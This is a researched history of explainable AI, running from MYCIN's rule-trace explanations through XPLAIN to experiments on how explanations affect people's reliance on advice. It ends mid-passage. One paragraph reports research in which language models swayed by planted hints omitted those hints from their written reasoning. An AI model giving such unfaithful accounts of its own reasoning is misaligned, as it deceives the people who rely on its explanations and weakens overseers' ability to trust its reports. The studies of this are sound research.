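# The history of explainable AI, from expert-system explanations to human-centered evaluation

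## What is explainable AI, and what is an explanation supposed to do?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make systems give reasons for their outputs in a form people can understand and use. The work began in the 1970s with programs that advised doctors. It now covers systems that recommend films, help banks make decisions and answer questions in ordinary language. In *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) found no clear agreement about what an explanation is or what makes one good.

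In 2016 a team at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began work on Sepsis Watch, a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection and the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. The program recalculates the risk every hour and shows high-risk patients in red on an iPad. A nurse watches the iPad and phones the emergency doctor. Some doctors wanted to know why the program had flagged a particular patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, told WIRED, "I wouldn't have a good answer" (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*).

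*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own account, reports that a red alert had a positive predictive value of 20%, meaning that about one alert in five was right. The team had made no deliberate effort to explain the scores, so the staff came up with their own explanations. Nurses began reading the patient's chart before they phoned, so that they could argue for the alert on medical grounds. One nurse wrongly believed that the program searched records for keywords, and one doctor told coworkers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who spent days shadowing the staff, collected these stories. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, describes what the nurses did as "repair", meaning the human work of fixing the disruptions a new system causes in a hospital's routines.

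Sendak and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that doctors already act on laboratory tests whose workings they could not describe, and that nobody fully understands how sepsis develops. To build confidence in the model without explaining its scores, the team checked it on the hospital's own data, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and handed out a one-page fact sheet warning that the model gives no rationale for a high score. Sarro's impression was that the tool did improve care in the end. But the developers concede that a clinical decision needs a justification even when a model's output does not, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes a lot of work.

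### Hand-written rules and learned models

The doctors' question had no ready answer because of the way the team built the program.

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote by hand, usually in the form "if this, then that." The SIRS criteria for sepsis are rules of this sort. As Popular Science describes them, a patient is at risk if two of four signs (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count) are abnormal. When a doctor asks why a SIRS alarm went off, the explanation is two abnormal readings, which the doctor can check. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of rules, could explain their conclusions in much the same way. MYCIN, which advised on infections, displayed the rule it was using.

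Engineers build a learned model without writing its rule themselves. They choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, supply examples with known answers, and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The Duke team trained its model on 50,000 patient records. The resulting model works, but its numbers mean very little when read one by one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the extreme case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they learn their own strategies during training, and how these strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word and are "inscrutable" even to the company that develops the model.

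In this field, a black box is a model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow by inspecting it. A simple formula that a company refuses to disclose is not a black box in this sense. Many learned models are not black boxes either. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defense research agency DARPA, give the example of logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. Managers can follow it and defend it to shareholders and regulators, but they cannot do the same with deep networks, the many-layered type of model that Sepsis Watch uses.

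Reading a black-box model doesn't explain its output, so a second program often produces an explanation afterward, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. A printed rule is faithful because it is the same rule the program applied. The Duke nurse's keyword theory was plausible but completely unfaithful. Models can also give unfaithful accounts of themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models frequently left them out of their written reasoning, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a newsletter article on the research.

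### Five purposes, and how they conflict

In their 1984 chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of the researchers behind MYCIN, give five overlapping reasons for providing explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

Understanding means knowing what knowledge the program contains and how it reasons. Builders need this to maintain the system, and users need it to use the system well. Debugging means finding the program's errors, and helping builders do this was one of Shortliffe's original reasons for displaying rules on the screen. Education helps users who want to learn the subject. Buchanan and Shortliffe noted that people who feel they have learned something are likely to use the system again. Acceptance means willingness to trust the system as a whole. Prospective users and their managers become more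 willing to trust it on new cases after finding its reasoning sensible in several test cases. Persuasion means convincing a user of a particular conclusion. A doctor is morally and legally responsible for a treatment, so the doctor has to know why the program recommends it and will sometimes need convincing.

Confalonieri and colleagues still gave nearly the same list in 2021. The Duke case suggests, though, that these purposes can arise separately. The hospital's managers accepted Sepsis Watch based on tests and meetings, without any explanation of individual scores, but the doctor on the phone wanted a reason to believe this alert about this patient.

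Buchanan and Shortliffe saw little tension among the five. They thought persuading users required the same kind of view into the program's reasoning as gaining their acceptance. Mueller and colleagues (2019) similarly considered persuasion a goal, but one that should come only from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. This is a reasonable hope for a program that can only display its own rules, because a doctor who reads a bad rule has some chance of spotting it. It is much less reasonable when the explanation is separate text that somebody can tune to please the reader. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive from persuasive explanations and warned that optimizing for what people prefer could build their cognitive biases into the result. Some organizations also want persuasion for its own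 sake. An online shop gains if an explanation makes a purchase more likely, whether or not the customer has understood anything.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this conflict in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from an AI. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Most knew enough to follow an argument but not enough to solve the problem. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw an argument in favor of each answer. The second group rated the argument helpful 83% of the time. They accepted 74.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% in the group without explanations. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong answers,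 58.0% compared with 54.2%.

With 25 people in a group, chance could easily produce that last gap of about four judgments in a hundred. It is safer to conclude that a well-liked argument did not visibly help people reject wrong answers. People who saw arguments both for and against each answer did somewhat better, accepting 46.9% of the wrong ones, though that group was just as small. A larger experiment had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a set income. Written explanations led people to follow the AI's predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change people's accuracy.

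### Reliance

An explanation should persuade people to follow an AI's advice only when the advice is right. Researchers call following the advice "reliance" and distinguish it from trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior that an observer can count. Someone may have to rely on a system they don't much trust. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the advice is right and whether the person follows it.

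| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance on an AI means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives this as a common definition but notes that the literature has not defined the term well.

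The Duke figures show how the cells work. Of 100 red alerts, about 20 are right. A doctor who treated all 100 patients for sepsis would overrely 80 times. A doctor who ignored every alert would be correct 80 times and underrely 20 times, which sounds like the better record until one remembers that those 20 patients have sepsis and get no treatment for it. The cells count errors without weighing them. (Duke wanted neither kind of doctor. The alert was a prompt to evaluate the patient, and the physician made the diagnosis.)

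The table also leaves out what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who already suspected sepsis before hearing a correct alert counts as relying appropriately, even if she didn't rely on the alert at all. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual remedy to the judge-advisor framework from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In AI studies, the judge normally commits to an answer first, then sees the advice, then answers again; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed include such a step. Researchers can then count how many people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how many who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

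Measured this way, both errors can be quite rare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on teams that answered questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI. When they started out correct, they switched to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time. But when the AIs agreed on an incorrect answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time.

### What a study can measure

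Counting good and bad decisions is one way to test an explanation, though Marusich and colleagues complain that few studies do it. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) lists four things that researchers measure in people: satisfaction, understanding (their "mental model"), trust, and the joint performance of human and machine in making decisions.

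Liking is how helpful or satisfying people rate an explanation on a questionnaire. Understanding refers to a person's mental model, which is their picture of how the system works and when it fails. Researchers can test it by asking the person to predict what the system will do with a new case. Trust is the attitude described above, and it is also usually measured with a questionnaire. Decision outcome is the quality of the final decision, measured against the truth or a set standard.

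These four do not rise and fall together, so questionnaires can't reliably replace decision experiments, even though they are easier to run. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they took its advice (r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation). Understanding can also improve without changing behavior. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier work by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which explanations in story form greatly improved people's grasp of a model's reasoning but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

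Whether people like an explanation is probably the least dependable guide to its quality. Palod and colleagues showed some participants a reasoning trace, the running text that certain language models produce before they answer. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers as correct, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgments were right, partly because those traces mostly accompanied wrong answers, so their suspicion was often justified. Participants also rated how well each kind of explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, and they rated the one-sided argument highest. A different model had written that argument afterwards, independently of the process that produced the answer. People's ratings therefore cannot replace a check of faithfulness, which has to compare the explanation with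 the model itself.

### The periods in outline

Explanation research began with the expert systems of the early 1970s and faded along with them after the mid-1980s. From about 2000, designers of systems that recommend films and products took it up. Deep learning brought it back to the center of AI in the 2010s. In 2016 the European Union adopted a data protection law that many people read as granting a right to an explanation, and in 2017 DARPA started its explainable AI program. Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions became much more common around 2020, and since about 2023 much of the work has turned to language models, which generate their own explanations.

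## How did the first expert systems explain their advice?

MYCIN, the best known of the early expert systems, helped doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections. Shortliffe, Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford University developed it during the 1970s. A doctor typed answers to MYCIN's questions about the patient and the laboratory results, and the program then listed the likely organisms and recommended drugs. The doctor could also ask the program questions during or after the consultation. The part of an expert system that answers such questions is called its explanation facility, and MYCIN's became the model for much of the later work.

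### Rules and goals

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as about 450 if-then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a short example, Rule 009, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical (a coccus), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true. It is not quite a probability, because the factors in many rules also reflect how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing drugs, as Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. When two pieces of evidence favor the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. In one consultation, the doctor initially gave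 *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised it in turn to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

The program stored its rules in LISP, a programming language that few doctors could read. The builders had composed all the rules from only about 60 basic functions, and they wrote an English template with blanks for each function. The program translated a rule into English by filling in the blanks. People who added new rules using the same functions didn't have to write the English versions themselves.

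MYCIN reasons by backward chaining, starting from what it has to find out. To identify an organism, it collects all the rules for inferring its identity and tries them one after another. If the program lacks a fact that a rule's premise mentions, finding that fact becomes a new goal, with its own set of rules to try. For facts that no rule can supply, such as the result of a stain, the program asks the doctor. Every question therefore comes from a rule that the program is trying to apply, which made the questions fairly easy to explain.

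### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

Shortliffe's original debugging aid for MYCIN was a command called RULE, which displayed in LISP the rule behind the program's current question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people at the weekly project meetings saw that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a doctor, and the group then devised templates for the translation. RULE was the program's only explanation facility when the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973.

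An essay published the same year by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, persuaded the Stanford group that this was too little. Gorry had worked on a program that used decision analysis to give good advice about kidney failure, but he had come to think that good advice was not enough. He thought experts improving such a program had to be able to see the steps of a deduction and the facts it used, in a doctor's terms, and correct them. RULE showed only one step. The Stanford group's intuition was that the doctors who would use the program needed explanations too, and a survey of physicians supported this almost ten years later.

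Randall Davis took up the problem in his thesis work on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct and extend MYCIN's rules. He replaced the RULE command with WHY, added a HOW command, and made MYCIN record its reasoning in a history tree. Each node of the tree is a goal, stored with the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried. For each rule, the node records whether it succeeded and, if not, which clause failed. When testing a rule creates a new goal, MYCIN places it below the old one. WHY moves up the tree toward the main goal, and HOW moves down into the branches that have already supplied facts.

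Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which a user does both. By question 15, MYCIN has established that the organism is a gram-negative rod and is facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. It now asks whether the patient acquired the infection in the hospital, and the user types WHY.

MYCIN first restates WHY as the question of why it is important to determine whether the infection was acquired in the hospital. It does this because WHY can mean several things, and the builders wanted to avoid language processing at this point. It then answers that the information will help determine the organism's category and displays Rule 037, separating the facts it has already established from the one still to be determined. If the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,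 a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

The user types WHY again to ask why the category matters, which moves the explanation up one level. MYCIN displays Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. If the organism and the known members of its category agree on certain properties, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.9 that each of those members is the organism's identity.

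The user now traces the reasoning in the opposite direction. MYCIN has numbered every line of its answers, so the user can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The user then types HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain. MYCIN prints "You said so [question 11]," and the branch ends because the user supplied that fact.

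After the program had given its advice, a doctor could also type questions in ordinary English. Carli Scott, then finishing a master's degree, did much of the work on this part. A dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns were enough for so narrow a subject. The program could even answer questions about conclusions it had not reached. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN looked up the rules that could have led to streptococcus, found only Rule 033, and reported that this rule requires a coccus, while the organism was already known to be a rod.

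### What a rule trace can and cannot give

All these answers are rule traces, or pieces of them. A rule trace displays the rules the program used, in the order it used them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, contrasts it with "canned text", sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. Canned text is easy to produce for a small system, but somebody can later change the program and forget to update the text. A rule trace always stays consistent with the program because it translates the rules themselves.

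The explanation also cannot contain anything that the rule leaves out. For serious *Pseudomonas* infections, MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that the rule for this choice does not mention why two drugs are better than one, which is that they strengthen each other's effect. A specialist would know this, but a less experienced doctor would not learn it from the explanation, even though the rule was correct and correctly applied.

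A trace also gives little overview, since the user mostly sees one rule at a time. MYCIN let users type a number after WHY to get a summary of several steps, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used it. In 1979 and 1980 the Stanford group held a seminar on cases where MYCIN had answered badly. Besides the missing reasons, they found that the program did not use earlier exchanges to interpret a question, and that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. Later Stanford projects, including ONCOCIN, which critiqued a doctor's own treatment plan, worked on some of these problems.

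### Trying to teach with MYCIN's rules

William Clancey ran into these limits when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) reports that MYCIN's explanations did very little to help a student learn, which greatly surprised him. Formal evaluations had shown that MYCIN gave good advice, and its builders had meant the explanations to be educational.

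His main example is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

A student who asks WHY will see this rule, but probably wants to know what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Clancey calls this kind of reason support knowledge, and MYCIN contained none. The people who wrote the rule needed that knowledge to write it, but the program could apply the rule without it.

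Support knowledge matters most when a rule should not apply. Another MYCIN rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this reason can decide to break the rule when a child might otherwise die from an infection. Neither MYCIN nor a student who had only memorized the rule would have a basis for making that exception.

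The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. Part of that order followed a sensible plan, of a kind Clancey calls strategic knowledge. The program established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This plan was implicit in the order of the rules' clauses. The 40 or so rules about particular bacteria all began with similar clauses to make the program check these things first. Other clauses prevented silly questions. A rule about alcoholism required that the patient be over 17, so that the program wouldn't ask whether a child drank. When MYCIN displayed such a rule, it did not distinguish the clauses that controlled its questions from the medical evidence.

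Below that level, MYCIN had no plan. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when someone had entered it. In one consultation it asked in quick succession about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital-acquired infection, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. The sequence had no underlying logic for a student to learn.

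Clancey used the term "structural knowledge" for the classifications that connect a general plan to particular medical facts. For example, following a plan to consider unusual causes when a patient's defenses are weakened requires knowing that steroids can weaken them and that *E. coli* is an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules relied on such classifications, but the program did not state them, not even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

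Adding the missing reasons is difficult because every reason has a further reason behind it. Clancey observes that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonding. His solution is to stop at a reason the listener already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth. He wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by connecting each to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholics can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defenses are low.

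He also found that a justification need not describe how an expert thinks. When the project members asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally went through. A justification can also help a student without being true. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by telling themselves that bacteria eat glucose. Biological research has discredited that explanation, but the rule is sound and the explanation still helps students remember it.

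### What NEOMYCIN changed

Clancey responded by reorganizing MYCIN's knowledge. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) describes the resulting program, which also covered diseases that a doctor might confuse with an infection, so that students could learn when to suspect an infection.

NEOMYCIN puts the strategy in separate rules, called meta-rules, which mention no particular disease. Davis had already added meta-rules to MYCIN, but his were themselves medical rules, which controlled the use of other medical rules. For a pelvic abscess, one of them put the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae ahead of those that mention gram-positive rods. This meta-rule applies the principle that one should consider common causes first, but does not state it, so each type of infection would need its own meta-rule. NEOMYCIN states such principles directly, as in the meta-rule "If there are unusual causes,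 then pursue them." When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program investigates the organisms that its classification of diseases marks as unusual causes. The same meta-rule works for any other disease in the classification.

This allowed an explanation facility to report the program's general strategy. Diane Warner Hasling worked with Clancey on WHY and HOW questions for NEOMYCIN. Because the meta-rules were so general, translating a rule into English was no longer enough, and the program had to connect the general strategy to the current case.

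Part of the old problem recurred in the meta-rules, whose order was itself a strategy that nothing in the program justified. For some of them, Clancey had no theory of the right order and simply picked one. He also lists NEOMYCIN among the systems that do not represent support knowledge for use in reasoning. A student could learn from it why the program considered unusual causes at a certain point, but the program still contained no explanation of why steroids make those causes likely.

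### XPLAIN and the Digitalis Advisor

William Swartout, at MIT, worked on this missing part. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped doctors set the dose of digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a useful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. High blood calcium is one condition that increases the danger, so the advisor checked for it and lowered the dose if it was present.

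Swartout had already made this program explain itself by translating its code into English. When asked how it handled calcium, it printed that if the level was above 10, it set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75" and added hypercalcemia, the medical term for high calcium, to "the reasons of reduction." This text is accurate, but the second step is only bookkeeping, and the text barely conveys that the patient will get less of the drug and doesn't connect calcium with the heart. Medical students and fellows who tried the advisor in 1979 sometimes asked for the kind of medical reason missing here.

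Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe. One can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The person who wrote the advisor knew why calcium mattered, used that knowledge to write the code, and did not put it in, because the code ran perfectly well without it. Swartout's idea was to have a computer write the program instead and keep a record of how it did so. This is XPLAIN. It needs two bodies of knowledge, both supplied by people:

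- The domain model holds facts of the kind found in a textbook, mainly about causes. High calcium increases the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. So does digitalis. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
- The domain principles hold methods, stated in general terms. One of them concerns any finding that can cause a dangerous change which the drug can also cause. If the patient has such a finding, reduce the dose.

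The automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. The principle just described fits this goal, so the Writer searches the domain model for findings that match it. High calcium and low potassium both match because each, like digitalis, can increase automaticity, which can lead to fibrillation. For calcium, the Writer replaces the general terms in the principle with "increased serum calcium" and "digitalis", then keeps refining the result until only basic operations remain, such as comparing or multiplying two numbers. It saves the whole tree of goals, along with the facts that matched.

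If a patient's calcium level is 13, which is above the threshold of 11, the finished program multiplies the planned dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. When the program asks for the calcium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN uses the saved tree to explain that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that increased calcium also causes increased automaticity, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if it finds increased calcium. If the doctor has just asked the same question about potassium, the answer is shorter and points out the parallel. XPLAIN also leaves out bookkeeping steps, which the people who write the principles can mark as of interest only to programmers.

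The Writer has to justify combinations as well. Before it writes code that reduces the dose twice for a patient with both high calcium and low potassium, it checks in the domain model that neither condition causes the other and that their effects are additive. This check exposed a mistake in the original advisor, which had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as one more condition that makes the heart sensitive to digitalis. When myxedema failed the check, Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old explanation facility had accurately reported the myxedema step, including its reduction factor of 0.67, even though the step itself was wrong.

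XPLAIN's justifications were only as good as the facts and principles people gave it. It prompted the developer for any numerical constants it needed, so it could tell a doctor why the dose went down but presumably not why it went down by a fifth. It could not help a doctor who was unsure what a question meant, such as whether "stable" kidney function includes function that is stable but poor. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the advisor, but not the parts that assess whether the patient is improving and adjust later doses accordingly.

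### Explainable Expert Systems and the end of this line

Swartout continued the work at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California. From the mid-1980s he, Robert Neches, Johanna Moore and others developed a successor called Explainable Expert Systems. It still generated the program and recorded the decisions behind it, but it separated more kinds of knowledge, including definitions of the terms a program uses. Moore worked on conversation, so that a user who had not understood an explanation could ask a follow-up question and get a different answer.

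Few builders of expert systems worked this way, probably in large part because it took so much effort. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to find out what the clauses were for, and he warned that his approach could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge." He also acknowledged that plain if-then rules, though they hid a great deal, let the Stanford group build and test a working program quickly at a time when little was known about how experts reason. Swartout considered saving effort by working out the reasons for a program after it was finished. He concluded that this would require about as much knowledge as writing the program from scratch, and that the result could be ambiguous because a piece of code may fit more than one reason.

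Interest in expert systems declined in the late 1980s, and many researchers moved to models that learn from data. XPLAIN relied on a record of the decisions made in writing a program. In a learned model, a training procedure sets the parameters, so there are no such decisions to record for each step.

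## Did explanations improve the judgment of expert-system users?

Most builders of expert systems assumed that users needed explanations, and a survey of doctors seemed to confirm it. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports questionnaire responses from 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, 41% of those in that group who received the questionnaire.

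The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a program should be able to do, on a scale from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions about diagnosis and treatment got the highest rating, +1.42, followed by availability at any time and place, at +1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored -0.45.

The survey doesn't show that the doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy, because its only two statements about accuracy required the program never to make an error, which is more than anyone expects of a human specialist. The doctors weren't asked whether it should be right as often as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that performed at the level of a human expert, as long as it also interacted well. They expected doctors to reject one that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was, and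 recommended that programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive."

The survey recorded what doctors near one medical center said they wanted, and 46% of them had no experience with computers at all. It could not show whether they would read explanations or make better decisions with them. In 1993 Jasbir Dhaliwal, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, complained that researchers had taken the need for explanations for granted ever since MYCIN, with no evidence that people used them or benefited from them. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, turned this complaint into a research program. They separated the question of what makes people open an explanation from the question of what it does to their learning, their opinions and their decisions. ("Knowledge-based system" was the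 usual name for expert systems in business research.)

### When people open an explanation

In Dhaliwal's experiment, 80 novices and experts used a program for financial analysis. They could ask why a conclusion mattered, how the program had reached it, or how it fitted into the overall strategy. Some explanations were "feedforward", general information that users could read before seeing the program's conclusions. Others were "feedback", which explained a conclusion they had already seen.

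Dhaliwal reports in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* that people used feedback explanations significantly more, and that they asked why and how more often than they asked about strategy. They opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the program very strongly or hardly at all. A user who fully agrees probably sees no need for an explanation, and one who completely disagrees may already have dismissed the advice. This is a problem for any explanation facility that waits for a question, because a user who agrees with the program when it is wrong is unlikely to open the explanation that might reveal the mistake.

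The effort of opening an explanation mattered too. Mao, in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, compared two versions of a financial program that contained the same information. One let users reach background explanations of financial concepts through hypertext links, which were still fairly new in 1995. Both the 26 professionals and the 29 students opened more of these explanations when they had links, and the linked version improved the accuracy of their decisions. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found differences between explanations that appeared automatically and those that users had to call up, and concluded that even a single keystroke might affect whether people look at an explanation.

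Gregor and Benbasat reviewed this work in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999) and concluded that well-designed explanations had improved performance and learning and had given users a better opinion of the system. They found that explanations matter to users who notice something odd in the output, who want to learn, or who need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the task. People will not use explanations that take too much effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing them automatically where this would not be intrusive and providing links elsewhere. They also recommended that explanations address the case at hand instead of the subject in general.

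### Agreement as a measure of success

The answer depends on what the experimenters counted as an improvement. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) describes one of the best-known experiments, in which 20 practicing auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The auditors received three types of explanation: a trace of the program's reasoning, a justification of that reasoning, and an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes the most.

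This fits what Clancey had found when he tried to teach with MYCIN's rules, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument helps explain it. Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data that support it, a "warrant" that connects the data to the claim, and "backing" that shows why the warrant is sound. In MYCIN's steroids rule, the data include the patient's steroid use, the rule itself is the warrant, and the backing is the support knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Gregor and Benbasat used Toulmin's model to argue that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to more trust and agreement.

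But Ye and Johnson measured whether auditors believed the advice, not whether they judged it well. They expected their results to apply to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Persuasion is riskiest in those fields because a user who accepts a well-argued mistake may never find out.

Everett's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that acceptance reflects careful evaluation. In it, 260 students used a simulated expert system to match products with manufacturing processes. Those who received justifications rated the system better on nearly everything, including its ease of use, which the justifications did not affect. They seem to have formed a good general impression of the system that influenced their other answers.

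Explanations also influenced professionals. In an experiment published in 2006, 146 insolvency specialists, 64 of them partners or managers and the rest more junior, used a fully working system on a complex case. They were more likely to follow its recommendation when it had an explanation facility. The senior specialists tended to consult explanations after seeing the recommendation, and the more of these explanations they used, the more closely they followed it. Following the recommendation more closely would improve their judgment only if the recommendation was sound. The results also suggest that expertise doesn't always protect people from being swayed by explanations. The much later *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, which had 529 participants, similarly reports that explanations led people who said they knew the task better into automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

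But researchers had a good reason to want users to accept more advice. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) describe a long record of people rejecting good advice from decision support systems (DSS). In earlier experiments, students ignored a program's advice even when they could see that it was outperforming them and they were being paid for good results. If a program is usually better than its user, an explanation that makes the user follow its advice more often will raise accuracy on average.

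Gönül and colleagues looked for the kind of explanation that persuades best. They showed 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a forecast and an explanation, and asked for a final forecast. They judged an explanation more successful the less a student changed the forecast. Long, confident explanations were the most effective at getting students to accept the forecast ranges. The problem with this approach is that anyone can write a long, confident explanation for a bad forecast.

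Dhaliwal and Benbasat's theory, as Gönül and colleagues summarize it, is that explanations help people learn, learning improves their decisions and their opinion of the system, and acceptance follows. But people can also accept advice without learning anything, because the explanation sounds authoritative. An experimenter who finds more acceptance therefore cannot infer from that alone that the earlier steps took place.

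### Accuracy, when the program is right

Henri Suermondt and Gregory Cooper came closer to a real test in the early 1990s. Their program, INSITE, explained the output of Bayesian belief networks, which represent a subject as variables linked by probabilities. From a set of findings, a network calculates how likely each diagnosis is. Many researchers thought such calculations were hard or impossible to explain. INSITE could show which findings supported or conflicted with a conclusion, identify the most influential one, and trace the chain of reasoning from that finding to the result.

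They tested it with ALARM, a network of 37 variables that interprets the monitors anesthesiologists watch during surgery. Six anesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each worked through 10 written cases. For every case they first wrote down their possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted the computer, then answered again. Each person had ALARM alone for half of the cases and ALARM with INSITE's explanations for the other half, which gave 65 assessments of each kind. An anesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged the diagnoses. Suermondt and Cooper report these results in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*:

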